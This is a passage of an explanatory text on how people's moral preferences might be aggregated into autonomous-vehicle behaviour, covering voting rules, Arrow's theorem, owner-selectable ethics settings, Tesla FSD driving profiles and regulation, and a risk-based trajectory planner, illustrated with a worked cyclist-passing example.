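Averaging people's weights looks gentler, since the minority's weights are part of the result. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton tested this for the kind of averaged voter model that Noothigattu and colleagues built from Moral Machine data. They represented each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length. Only its direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves all the rankings unchanged. If the options vary evenly in every direction, groups whose arrows are 90° apart disagree about half of all pairs of options, and groups 180° apart disagree about every pair. The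 minority then wins this share of the disputes:

minority's share = (angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the two groups)

When the preferences of a 40% minority lie at 90° to the majority's, the average lies about 34° from the majority's, so the minority wins 37% of disputes. At 150° it wins 26%, and at 180° it wins none. The minority loses influence as the disagreement grows, which is when it needs influence most. These results assume that each group is unanimous and that everyone answers honestly.

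Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a replacement called the angular mean. It is the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to the voters' arrows, weighted by each group's size. If the voters split into a 60% majority and a 40% minority, the angular mean lies 40% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, whatever the angle between them.

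| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Minority wins, ordinary average | Minority wins, angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 40% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 40% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 40% |

Baharav and colleagues proved that however many groups there are, each agrees with the resulting rankings on at least its own share of comparisons, again provided the options vary evenly. They then tested the method on models of 137 Moral Machine voters. Any two voters' arrows were only 21° apart on average, and every method did well, with even the worst-served voter agreeing with about 81% of comparisons. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features on which voters differed most. On a scale where 1 means that the worst-served voter gets exactly a fair share, the ordinary average fell to 0.4, while the angular mean scored 1.9.

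The ordinary average can fail badly, but only when voters disagree far more than they did in the full data. The fair share is also a low standard, because each voter counted as a group of one and was entitled to just 1/137 of the comparisons. A score of 1.9 therefore means that at least one voter agreed with only about 1.4% of the comparisons.

A carmaker could instead keep holding votes but count them proportionally. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) looks for rules under which a group with 40% of the voters, if it always agrees, approves at least 40% of the decisions. One such rule, proportional approval voting, gives a voter 1 point for the first decision she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and maximises the total. In the fleet's 1,000 choices, the majority's 600th win adds 60 × 1/600 = 0.1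 points and the minority's 400th adds 40 × 1/400 = 0.1, so the rule splits the choices 600 to 400. All the decisions must be known in advance to use this rule, but Sequential Phragmén, which has a similar guarantee, can handle them one at a time.

Chandak and colleagues also fitted a model to the Moral Machine answers from each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds, each on a set of options chosen to provoke disagreement. They then trained a single model on equal numbers of answers from every country. It chose the option with the most votes in 84% of the rounds, so it mostly acted like a plurality vote rather than a blend of the countries' views. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more evenly than the single model did.

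However, dividing decisions fairly between the two groups does not make cyclists fairly safe. If the minority wins 400 of the 1,000 passes, cyclists still get the Close pass 600 times and can't tell in advance which kind is coming. Proportionality makes more sense across different questions. The minority might decide how cars pass cyclists, while the majority decides how quickly cars pull away from traffic lights. Somebody would then have to decide how much each question counts.

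### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Sometimes there is no majority view to follow. Suppose three people vote on the cyclist example:

- A rule-keeper who also worries about cyclists ranks the options Wait, Wide pass, Close pass.
- A commuter who hates waiting, but would rather give the cyclist room, ranks them Wide pass, Close pass, Wait.
- Someone who wants the least total harm ranks them Close pass, Wait, Wide pass.

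Wait beats Wide pass, Wide pass beats Close pass, and Close pass beats Wait, each by two votes to one. A trajectory planner that kept comparing its current path with one alternative at a time, and switched whenever the majority preferred the alternative, would never settle on a path. An engineer could fix the order of the comparisons, but the order would decide the result. If the planner compares Wait with Wide pass first, and then compares the winner with Close pass, the car makes the Close pass. If it compares the two passes first, the car waits.

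Arrow's theorem shows that this problem extends beyond head-to-head voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that no rule for combining rankings can meet together when a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. The rule must handle every combination of rankings (unrestricted domain), always produce a ranking without cycles (social ordering), follow unanimous strict preferences (weak Pareto), not let one person's strict preferences always decide the result (non-dictatorship), and compare two options using only people's rankings of those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

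Head-to-head voting fails the social ordering condition. Borda scoring fails independence, so adding a Very close pass could change its winner. Few people would give up weak Pareto, although Szabo and Modgil's method violates the equivalent condition for moral theories. Every rule that uses rankings alone has some fault, so a carmaker that relies on one has to choose which fault to accept.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where a simple majority works, and it doesn't mean that cycles are common. Suppose the only question is how much room to leave a cyclist, and each person has a favourite gap and likes other gaps less the further they are from it. These preferences are called single-peaked. Three people with favourites of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 metres would choose 1.5, which beats each of the others by two votes to one. The economist Duncan Black showed that single-peaked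 preferences rule out cycles. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, adds that the rankings in the standard example of a cycle can't all be single-peaked, however the options are arranged along a line.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) cites a broader condition by the economist Amartya Sen, which voters can meet by all agreeing that a particular option is not the worst of the three. The hundred cyclist voters meet it because none of them ranks Wait last. Anyone who prefers one of the passes to Wait must therefore also prefer it to the other pass, so a cycle is impossible however many people hold each view.

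The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) interprets it as a limit on what a rule can do with so little information. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging people's scores, because averaging adds one person's strength of preference to another's. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who proved the theorem, rejected such sums because he thought they were meaningless.

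### How much people care

Those sums are useful because they reflect how strong people's preferences are, which a vote ignores. Suppose 60 commuters slightly prefer the Close pass, by 1 point each, and 40 cyclists prefer the Wide pass by 3 points each. The commuters win the vote 60 to 40, although the cyclists' preferences add up to 120 points against the commuters' 60.

Unfortunately, nobody can measure these points directly. If the carmaker gives everyone the same scale, from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, the commuters win again because the scale hides how much more the cyclists have at stake. If people can choose any number, they have a reason to exaggerate. Giving everyone the same number of points to divide among many driving questions would discourage exaggeration and show what each person cares about most, but not whether a cyclist cares more than a commuter.

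Some people refuse to trade one value off against another. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) imagines one person who thinks excessive pollution must never be allowed and another who thinks nobody may ever be denied the right to drive as they like. Their preferences are opposed and infinitely strong. A designer could cap the strength of each preference so that they can be averaged, but that would misrepresent what both people believe.

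A carmaker could also ignore reported feelings and count physical stakes, such as injuries and minutes of delay. This is more reliable, but the carmaker would need an exchange rate between injuries and minutes, which is part of what it was asking people about.

### Dishonest answers

Averaging rewards people for misstating their views. Feffer and colleagues proved that, in their two-group model, the majority can always choose answers that make the average exactly match its true preferences, whatever the minority reports.

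Suppose 60% of people care only about avoiding delay and 40% care only about leaving cyclists a wide gap. The majority's weights for (delay, gap) are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1). If everyone is honest, the average is (0.6, 0.4) and the car gives some weight to the gap. But the majority can answer as though it disliked wide gaps, with weights of (0.75, −0.67). The average is then about (0.45, 0), and the car ignores the gap. The minority can't improve on its honest answer, so neither side has a reason to change, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues found that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium of this kind. When the groups have nearly opposite views and are similar in size, no such equilibrium exists, so at least one side always has a reason to change its answers.

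Visitors who clicked through the Moral Machine for fun were probably not answering strategically. To do that, people would need to know roughly what everyone else thought and expect their answers to affect real cars. Drivers' associations and cycling campaigns might well meet both conditions if a government ran the survey.

Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's incentive to lie, but with two unanimous groups it adopts the majority's weights. Picking one person at random and following her views also removes the incentive to lie, and it gives a 40% minority 40% of the decisions on average, but it lets a random draw determine everyone's safety. Chandak and colleagues note that none of the proportional rules they study can prevent strategic voting. A carmaker can reduce strategic voting by surveying a random sample, whose members can't easily coordinate, but any counting rule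 that eliminates it has other drawbacks.

Manipulation can also happen before people are asked for their preferences. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines how someone might bias AI systems by manipulating society's aggregate values. For example, an advertising campaign that taught drivers to resent cyclists would change their honest answers, so a test for dishonest answers would not detect it.

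### Mistaken and prejudiced answers

People can answer honestly and still be wrong about the facts. Suppose all hundred cyclist voters mistakenly believe that waiting is harmless to the people in the car. Because of this, they would give Wait a total harm of 2 instead of 6 and a highest individual harm of 2 instead of 4, and all hundred would choose it. After learning about rear-end collisions, 45 would switch to the Close pass and 35 to the Wide pass. Giving people the figures before the survey would correct the mistake, but they would need to trust whoever supplied them.

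Prejudice is harder to correct. A designer can delete features such as gender from the model, but the model needs a weight for injuries to cyclists, and someone who dislikes cyclists can express that through the weight. Seth Baum raises the case of antisocial people who might train cars to drive especially dangerously. Excluding them seems reasonable, but someone would have to define who counts as antisocial, and ideas about who is unfit to be heard have changed greatly over time.

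Some philosophers would count the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and had thought carefully. That would remove plain errors, but Seth Baum doubts that it always improves people's values. He points to the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children. A designer would also have to choose between solitary reflection and group discussion, which has faults such as groupthink. A carmaker can inform people and ask for their reasons, but nobody knows what they would think after ideal reflection, and someone who claims to know may be substituting their own view.

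### Three choices no vote can make for itself

Seth Baum argues that society has no single set of aggregate values for a machine to find. Before combining any views, a designer has to decide whose views or interests count (standing), how to find out what their values are (measurement), and what rule to use to combine them (aggregation). A vote can't settle these questions on its own, because it already needs voters, a ballot and a way of counting. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to let them have it.

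The choice of whose preferences to count can by itself reverse a result. Suppose a town has 60 drivers and 40 non-drivers. The drivers prefer the Close pass to the Wide pass by 40 to 20, while the non-drivers prefer the Wide pass by 35 to 5. A carmaker that surveys only the drivers gets a two-to-one majority for the Close pass, but if it surveys the whole town, the Wide pass wins by 55 to 45.

A car that learns from its occupants' settings gives standing only to them, so pedestrians' preferences about how it drives don't count. Seth Baum is mainly concerned with speed, because driving faster benefits the occupants while the extra pollution harms everyone. He cites a study in which a car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how it was programmed.

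About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and surveys and elections usually leave them out. Seth Baum suggests that this may not matter much as long as their parents have standing. That is less reassuring on the road, where a parent who drives her own child to school may welcome cars that go faster past other people's children. Future generations will live with the pollution but can't vote or answer surveys, so the designer has to choose who speaks for them.

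How to measure preferences is just as unsettled. In one of Seth Baum's examples, an environmentalist likes to drive fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from a questionnaire would save energy. One could argue that either car reflects her true values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The estimated rates ranged from −6% a year, which values future gains above present ones, to infinity, which gives future gains no value. Some of this range comes from differences in what people were valuing, but much of it seems to come from differences in method.

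Designers can also choose an aggregation rule without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from everyone who talked to it, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Similarly, if a robotaxi company adjusted its cars' objective using passengers' ratings after each trip, someone who rated 500 trips a year would have 500 times as much influence as a visitor who rated one, and pedestrians would have none.

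### Where aggregation enters a machine's decision

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) build on this argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* by distinguishing three kinds of aggregation that designers may confuse. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an option, such as each person's injuries, into an overall evaluation. Uncertainty aggregation averages these evaluations across the situations the machine may be in and the moral views that may be correct, weighting each combination by its probability. Choice aggregation turns several people's rankings into a collective choice.

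They place these in a three-stage decision. In moral evaluation, the machine identifies what matters about each option and scores it. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into permissible and impermissible. In moral decision, it picks one of the permissible options.

The car behind the cyclist would use all three kinds of aggregation. Adding up the injuries from each option is value aggregation, which belongs to evaluation. The oncoming driver's figure of 3 for the Wide pass might come from uncertainty aggregation. If the figure is 30 when a car is coming, which happens one time in ten, and 0 otherwise, the average is 3. Uncertainty aggregation can also enter the assessment stage if designers are unsure where to draw the line between permissible and impermissible. Choice aggregation belongs mainly to the last stage, when people vote on the remaining options.

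The designer may settle much of the decision before people vote by choosing which options to permit. If the designer permits only options with a total harm of 6 or less, Wait and Close pass remain, and Wait wins the hundred people's vote by 55 to 45. If the limit is 5, the vote can't change the outcome because only Close pass remains. The same is true if the designer instead forbids any option that puts more than 3 on one person, which leaves only Wide pass.

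Baum and Slavkovik illustrate the same problem with software that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. They give removal one mark in favour and one against, and they give leaving the photograph up two in favour and one against. If the software requires at least two marks in favour, the only option it may choose is leaving the photograph up. If a single mark against an option rules it out, the software may do neither.

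They argue that social aggregation, which means combining people's judgements, can't replace this moral work and only moves it elsewhere. A carmaker that says it follows the public has still decided whom to ask, what to ask about, which options to offer and how to count the answers. These decisions are also harder to see than a stated principle. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the formula used to train a language model on pooled judgements a hidden ballot box.

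### Whether a fair procedure needs fewer moral premises

A supporter of voting can accept all this and reply that some moral premises are easier to share than others. People who disagree about whether total harm matters more than the greatest individual risk may still agree that everyone on the road should have an equal say. Halpern and colleagues similarly present the task as finding fair principles for including the different values people hold. Once a procedure settles whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, it can be applied to thousands of questions, whereas a full moral theory has to settle every trade-off between injuries, rules and delay. Even Seth Baum allows that such a procedure can reduce how far designers impose their own views.

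This is a good reply to the objection that relocating moral judgement achieves nothing. Moving a dispute is worthwhile if people can agree more easily there. But having few premises is not enough. The choice between surveying drivers and surveying everyone is a single premise, and it reversed the town's decision. Modest premises can also conflict. Each of Arrow's five conditions looks reasonable, but no rule meets them all.

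A carmaker can at least check how much its procedural choices matter by counting the same answers under several defensible rules, with and without different groups, and seeing whether the result changes. Wait beats both passes in head-to-head votes and also wins under Borda scoring, so the car can wait even if people disagree about which of those two rules to use. If the result depends on who was asked, as it did in the town, the carmaker has to defend that choice openly, so voting doesn't spare its designers from moral argument.

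### Limits on what a vote can decide

A majority does less damage if some things are not up for a vote. A legislature could give everyone outside the car a right not to face a risk of more than 4 injuries per ten million manoeuvres. This rules out the Close pass, which exposes the cyclist to a risk of 5, and Wait then beats the Wide pass by 65 to 35. Wait causes one more injury in total than the Close pass, but the right protects people who have no say in the vote, including the child on a bicycle.

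Other limits give a person control over a decision instead of protection from it. Baum and Slavkovik discuss Sen's liberalism condition, under which certain individuals have the final say over particular issues, whatever others prefer. They think it suits personal devices best but may also apply to shared systems such as self-driving cars, where a representative of the people affected might hold a veto.

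Sen also proved that this condition can conflict with weak Pareto. Suppose Ann and Ben each own an automated vehicle with an optional brisk ride that affects only the person inside. Ann would most like neither car to use it, but she would rather her own car used it than Ben's, because she thinks he would enjoy it too much. Ben would most like Ann's car to use it, because he thinks she needs livening up, and he would rather his own car used it than neither. If each controls their own car, "neither" ranks above "Ann's car", and "Ben's car" ranks above "neither". But both prefer "Ann's car" to "Ben's car", so weak Pareto ranks it higher and the three options form a cycle.

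The sensible solution is to ignore what Ann and Ben want for each other's comfort, even when they agree. This works because the brisk ride affects nobody else. An owner has a much weaker claim to decide alone how a car passes a cyclist, because that always affects the cyclist too.

Limits also need a fallback, because in fog every option might put too much risk on someone. Baum and Slavkovik suggest that a machine with no permissible option could choose the least objectionable one, ask a human or put off acting. A car with a cyclist ahead and an impatient driver behind may only have time to choose the least objectionable option, so somebody has to rank the impermissible options in advance too.

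## One rule for every car, or a setting for each owner

A carmaker could avoid combining everyone's views by letting each owner or rider choose how the car weighs their safety against other people's. People who drive themselves already make such choices, and an owner may resent a company or a government making them for her. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, work out how such a control might operate and who would be responsible for the results.

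### A dial for weighing lives

The simplest version of the owner's setting has three modes. In altruistic mode, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it sacrifices other people to save its passengers. In impartial mode, it counts every life equally and minimises deaths.

Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a dial that turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, x, sets the weight on a passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on anyone else's. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and takes the path with the lower result. Suppose that swerving gives the passenger a 50% chance of dying, while going straight gives a pedestrian a 90% chance. With x at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70%, going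 straight would score 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car, with x at 0.5, would still swerve.

The same sum, with injuries in place of deaths, gives these scores in the cyclist example:

- Wait: 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x
- Close pass: 5(1 − x) = 5 − 5x
- Wide pass: 3x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − x

The car waits if x is below about 0.43 and makes the Close pass if x is higher. An impartial owner at 0.5 therefore gets the same manoeuvre as a completely selfish one at 1. No position produces the Wide pass, because the dial weighs the occupant against everyone else as a group and ignores how the risk is divided among individuals. Whoever designs the dial therefore decides which moral views an owner can express. The man who wants to protect whoever is most at risk can't express his, and the rule-keeper can get Wait only by pretending to care less about herself than about strangers.

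Contissa and colleagues consider protecting the person most at risk, but find the results counterintuitive. In their example, a car can go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Under this principle, the car should swerve. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would face a 45% chance of death if the car swerved and 22.5% if it went straight.

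### Who would be liable

Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a serious danger that they did not cause and cannot otherwise avoid. Contissa and colleagues think this defence of necessity could cover a human driver who stays on course and kills pedestrians to save his own life. A programmer who made the same choice in advance would have a weaker claim to the defence, because her own life was never in danger. With the dial, the person choosing is also the person at risk, so Contissa and colleagues argue that the defence could apply again. The manufacturer would mostly escape liability, which might help it bring cars to market.

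The passenger might still have to pay compensation, and insurers would probably charge more for selfish settings. There would also have to be a limit on how selfish a setting could be. Without one, an owner who valued her life 99 times as much as a stranger's would have a car that killed the stranger for certain to avoid a 2% risk to herself. Contissa and colleagues leave the limit to legislation and the courts. They accept a point they credit to Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, that a manufacturer would share liability if its dial offered illegal choices.

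However, the necessity defence seems a poor fit. It excuses people who act under immediate danger, whereas an owner may set the dial months before any crash. Contissa and colleagues themselves argue that choosing in advance removes the usual legal distinction between steering into someone and failing to steer away. It is hard to see why the excuse of necessity would still apply.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

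In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans which kind of car they considered moral and which they would buy. They ran six online surveys between June and November 2015, each with 182 to 451 participants.

In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one. In the third, participants imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. Even with a relative on board, they rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

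Participants in the fourth survey divided 100 points among several kinds of car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

The last two surveys asked about regulation. Participants on average opposed laws that would enforce the sacrifice, even when it would save ten lives. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary to get the cars that people consider best, but could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology.

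The participants were recruited through an online work platform, paid 25 cents each, and asked an unfamiliar question. The surveys also asked them to picture their own deaths, which a car advertisement would not do. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap might not last. Waymo's riders already use cars whose objective the company sets. This suggests that many people don't insist on choosing the objective themselves, although Waymo doesn't advertise a car that would sacrifice its riders.

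Later studies have tested parts of this result. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car and included a self-sacrifice condition. Participants generally spared as many people as possible. This supports the finding about moral judgement, but participants were in no real danger and the study did not test what people would buy. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, which may not reflect real situations. Lu and colleagues also put the purchase question to GPT-4o. Before they retrained the model, its answers consistently favoured others over itself even when family members were at risk, unlike those of Bonnefon's participants.

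### Why every owner might choose self-protection

Gogoll and Müller, cited by Contissa and colleagues, argue that one mandatory setting would serve everyone better than personal ones. They expect personal settings to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had cooperated.

Suppose Ann and Ben each own a car that can be set either to minimise total harm or to protect its owner. Switching a car to self-protection spares its owner 1 serious injury per ten million trips but causes 3 more to the other person. The table shows each person's resulting injury rate, using invented figures.

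| | Ben's car minimises total harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's car minimises total harm | Ann 6, Ben 6 | Ann 9, Ben 5 |
| Ann's car protects Ann | Ann 5, Ben 9 | Ann 8, Ben 8 |

If Ben's car minimises total harm, Ann can cut her rate from 6 to 5 by choosing self-protection. If Ben's car protects Ben, she can cut it from 9 to 8. Ben faces the same incentives, so both choose self-protection and each have a rate of 8, although a common rule of minimising total harm would have given them 6. With a million owners, a voluntary agreement would be even harder to sustain, because one owner's choice hardly affects any other owner. Carmakers that chose the setting would face similar pressure, because passengers buy or hire the cars.

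The argument depends on self-protection doing more harm than good overall, which isn't always the case. In the cyclist example, the Close pass reduces the occupant's injuries by 4 compared with Wait and adds 3 to the cyclist's. Someone who drove and cycled equally often would be safer if every car made the Close pass. The dilemma would return if better protection against rear-end collisions cut the occupant's injuries under Wait to 2, because the Close pass would then spare her only 2 injuries and still add 3 to the cyclist's.

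It also assumes that owners endanger one another. Suppose that of the 3 injuries each self-protective car inflicts, 2.5 fall on pedestrians and cyclists who own no car, and only 0.5 on the other owner. If Ann and Ben both choose self-protection, each has a rate of 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, which is better than 6, so neither has a selfish reason to want a common rule. The case for one would then depend on fairness to people without cars, which is a good reason but a different one from the prisoner's dilemma.

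Some owners also care about other people's safety. Ann would choose to minimise total harm if she gave Ben's injuries more than a third of the weight of her own, which means a dial position below 0.75. Insurance could also change her choice, because most owners would find self-protection a bad bargain if their premiums reflected all 3 of the injuries it inflicts. But a rich owner could still pay to put strangers at risk, and many people would object to that even if the premiums covered the compensation.

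Finally, a common rule helps only if people use the cars. Suppose human-driven cars cause 20 injuries for every 8 caused by self-protective automated vehicles and every 6 caused by those that minimise total harm. If 59% of cars were automated and self-protective, the average would be 0.59 × 8 + 0.41 × 20 = 12.9. If a rule requiring automated cars to minimise total harm cut their share to 21%, the average would be 0.21 × 6 + 0.79 × 20 = 17.1. The rule would reduce injuries only if the share stayed above about 51%. The 59% and 21% figures are medians from Bonnefon and colleagues' last survey, which measured willingness to buy and can't predict market share. Still, a government could reasonably check how buyers respond before imposing a rule that favours people outside the car.

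*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings in favour of having none. But even if a carmaker left out a control labelled "ethics", the trajectory planner would still weigh a cyclist's risk against that of the car's occupant.

### The driving styles that owners can choose now

Tesla lets owners choose how aggressively its driver-assistance software drives, but no carmaker is known to sell a setting for choosing whom to sacrifice in a crash. Teslas with this software are not fully automated, because a human must supervise. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, says a car with the software "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible.

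Earlier versions of Tesla's FSD software let owners set a maximum speed. According to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Tesla replaced this setting in 2025 with five profiles, from the cautious Sloth to the aggressive Mad Max. Each profile sets the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Tesla describes Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, as quoted in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

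In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about Mad Max, after drivers reported that it could exceed speed limits. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the agency called the human driver "fully responsible" for driving and obeying traffic law. NHTSA had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the software after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

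This resembles the arrangement that Contissa and colleagues propose, in which the user chooses the setting and is liable. But their dial has a stated meaning, while the behaviour of Tesla's profiles can change with each software update. IT之家 reports complaints that the Standard profile drove too fast and that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the company had no plans to bring back the maximum speed setting, yet drivers still pay the fines. It is unfair to hold someone responsible for a choice whose effects she can't predict, although a supervising driver can at least intervene.

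European regulators have limited how much owners can choose. The version of Tesla FSD that RDW approved in April 2026 let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit. In September, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that this function was unlawful. It also objected to a second function that adjusts speed to the surroundings. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, also says that letting the car adapt its speed to other traffic departs from current legislation.

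Germany's transport ministry accepted a speed margin of 10% because slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. This reasoning is plausible on a motorway but weaker on a residential street, where the people at risk include pedestrians who gain nothing from faster traffic. In November, RDW approved cutting the margin from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) adds that the margin now resets to zero whenever the car starts. EU member states may vote on wider approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

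The cap matters because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. At 50% over the limit, it carries 2.25 times as much energy into a collision as at the limit, and at 10% over, 1.21 times. But the cap works only if the car has the correct limit. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) describes a three-day test by the safety group Johanna.be, which set the margin to zero. The car still exceeded the 30 km/h limit on 16 of 29 road segments in Brussels, and its top speeds on those 16 averaged 44 km/h. It often displayed the limit as 50 km/h. If a driver allowed 10% above that mistaken figure, the car could do 55 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

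The car also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it, though it generally yielded to cyclists and pedestrians. The group tested one car on selected roads, so it couldn't measure how common these faults are. Still, the results show that restricting owners' choices won't correct errors in the underlying software.

Removing the owner's choice altogether doesn't guarantee lawful driving either. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. NHTSA's notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries, and the agency hasn't decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the agency can't attribute the speeding to a human driver.

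### Settings that affect only the rider

Owners have a strong claim to choose the cabin temperature, the music and which of two equally safe roads the car takes. Whether a setting is private depends on how it affects other people's risk, and some settings labelled as comfort are less private than they seem. Gentler braking endangers nobody if the car starts braking earlier, but it puts others at risk if the car takes longer to stop. Faster cornering, shorter following distances and narrower gaps to cyclists all endanger other people.

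A legislature could let owners make their cars safer for others than the law requires, but not more dangerous. The planner would apply the owner's preferences only after excluding paths that put too much risk on anyone outside the car. If the standard manoeuvre were the Close pass, an owner could choose Wait instead, cutting the cyclist's figure from 5 to 2 and raising the occupant's from 0 to 4. She could not choose the Wide pass, even to protect the cyclist, because it would raise the oncoming driver's figure from 0 to 3. She would also need to consider her passengers, since a child in the back seat has not agreed to take on extra risk for a stranger.

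Such a rule would still need a collective decision about which manoeuvre is the standard. If the law made Wait the standard, no owner could choose the Close pass, because it would put more risk on the cyclist. If the law made the Close pass the standard, cyclists would get a safer manoeuvre only when the owner of the car behind them had chosen one.

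## Putting the chosen values into the software that plans the car's path

An engineer has to turn any decision about how cars should pass cyclists into something a trajectory planner can compute, whether a legislature, a carmaker or an owner makes that decision. "Put safety first" isn't precise enough, because all three people in the cyclist example could agree with it and still choose different manoeuvres.

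One formula can express all three of their views by giving each option a cost:

cost = a × total injuries + b × highest individual risk + c if the option breaks a traffic rule

The planner picks the option with the lowest cost. The costs in the cyclist example are:

- Wait: 6a + 4b
- Close pass: 5a + 5b + c
- Wide pass: 7a + 3b + c

Wait beats the Close pass when c is greater than a − b, and beats the Wide pass when c is greater than b − a, so the car waits exactly when c is greater than the difference between a and b. If c is smaller than that difference, the car makes the Close pass when a is larger and the Wide pass when b is larger. Only the proportions between the weights matter, so a public decision has to set only two ratios, such as b/a and c/a.

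Averaging moral theories, weighted by the engineer's credence in each, produces the same formula, with a = 0.45, b = 0.35 and c = 0.2k. The code would be the same whether the weights came from her credences, a survey or a statute.

The formula has only two ratios to set, but it leaves out delay. With k at 1, Wait beats the Close pass by only 0.1, so the car will pass if the carmaker adds a delay penalty of more than 0.1 to Wait. An extra injury per ten million manoeuvres carries a penalty of 0.45, so the car will pass once the delay from 45 million waits counts as worse than one serious injury. At 30 seconds per wait, that delay is about 43 years, which many people would think worse than one injury. A legislature that fixed a, b and c but left delay to the carmaker would in effect let the carmaker decide whether the car waits or passes.

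### A planner that spreads risk

The formula also needs risk figures for real scenes. The planner described in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) estimates the risk that each possible path poses to every road user. It then sorts the paths into four levels of validity and follows the lowest-cost path in the best level available.

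Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path and a spread of positions around it, and the planner calculates the probability of a collision from these predictions. Harm is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the chance of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from US crash records. It depends on the angle of impact, the part of the vehicle hit, whether the person is inside a vehicle, and how much the crash would change their speed. The planner calculates each party's change in speed by multiplying the closing speed by the other party's share of their combined mass. For example, if a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding 35 km/h slower, the cyclist's speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The model leaves out age, gender and other personal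 features.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above this limit only if no path stays below it. In one illustration, overtaking cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them. If no valid path exists, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues don't say what the limit should be, but they point out that speed limits and minimum gaps already imply one.

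Four principles make up the risk part of the cost:

risk cost = w₁ × average risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × worst harm − w₁ × responsibility

Inequality is the average gap in risk between any two people. In the cyclist example, the first two terms are:

| Option | Average risk | Average gap between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| Close pass | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Wide pass | 2.33 | 1.33 |

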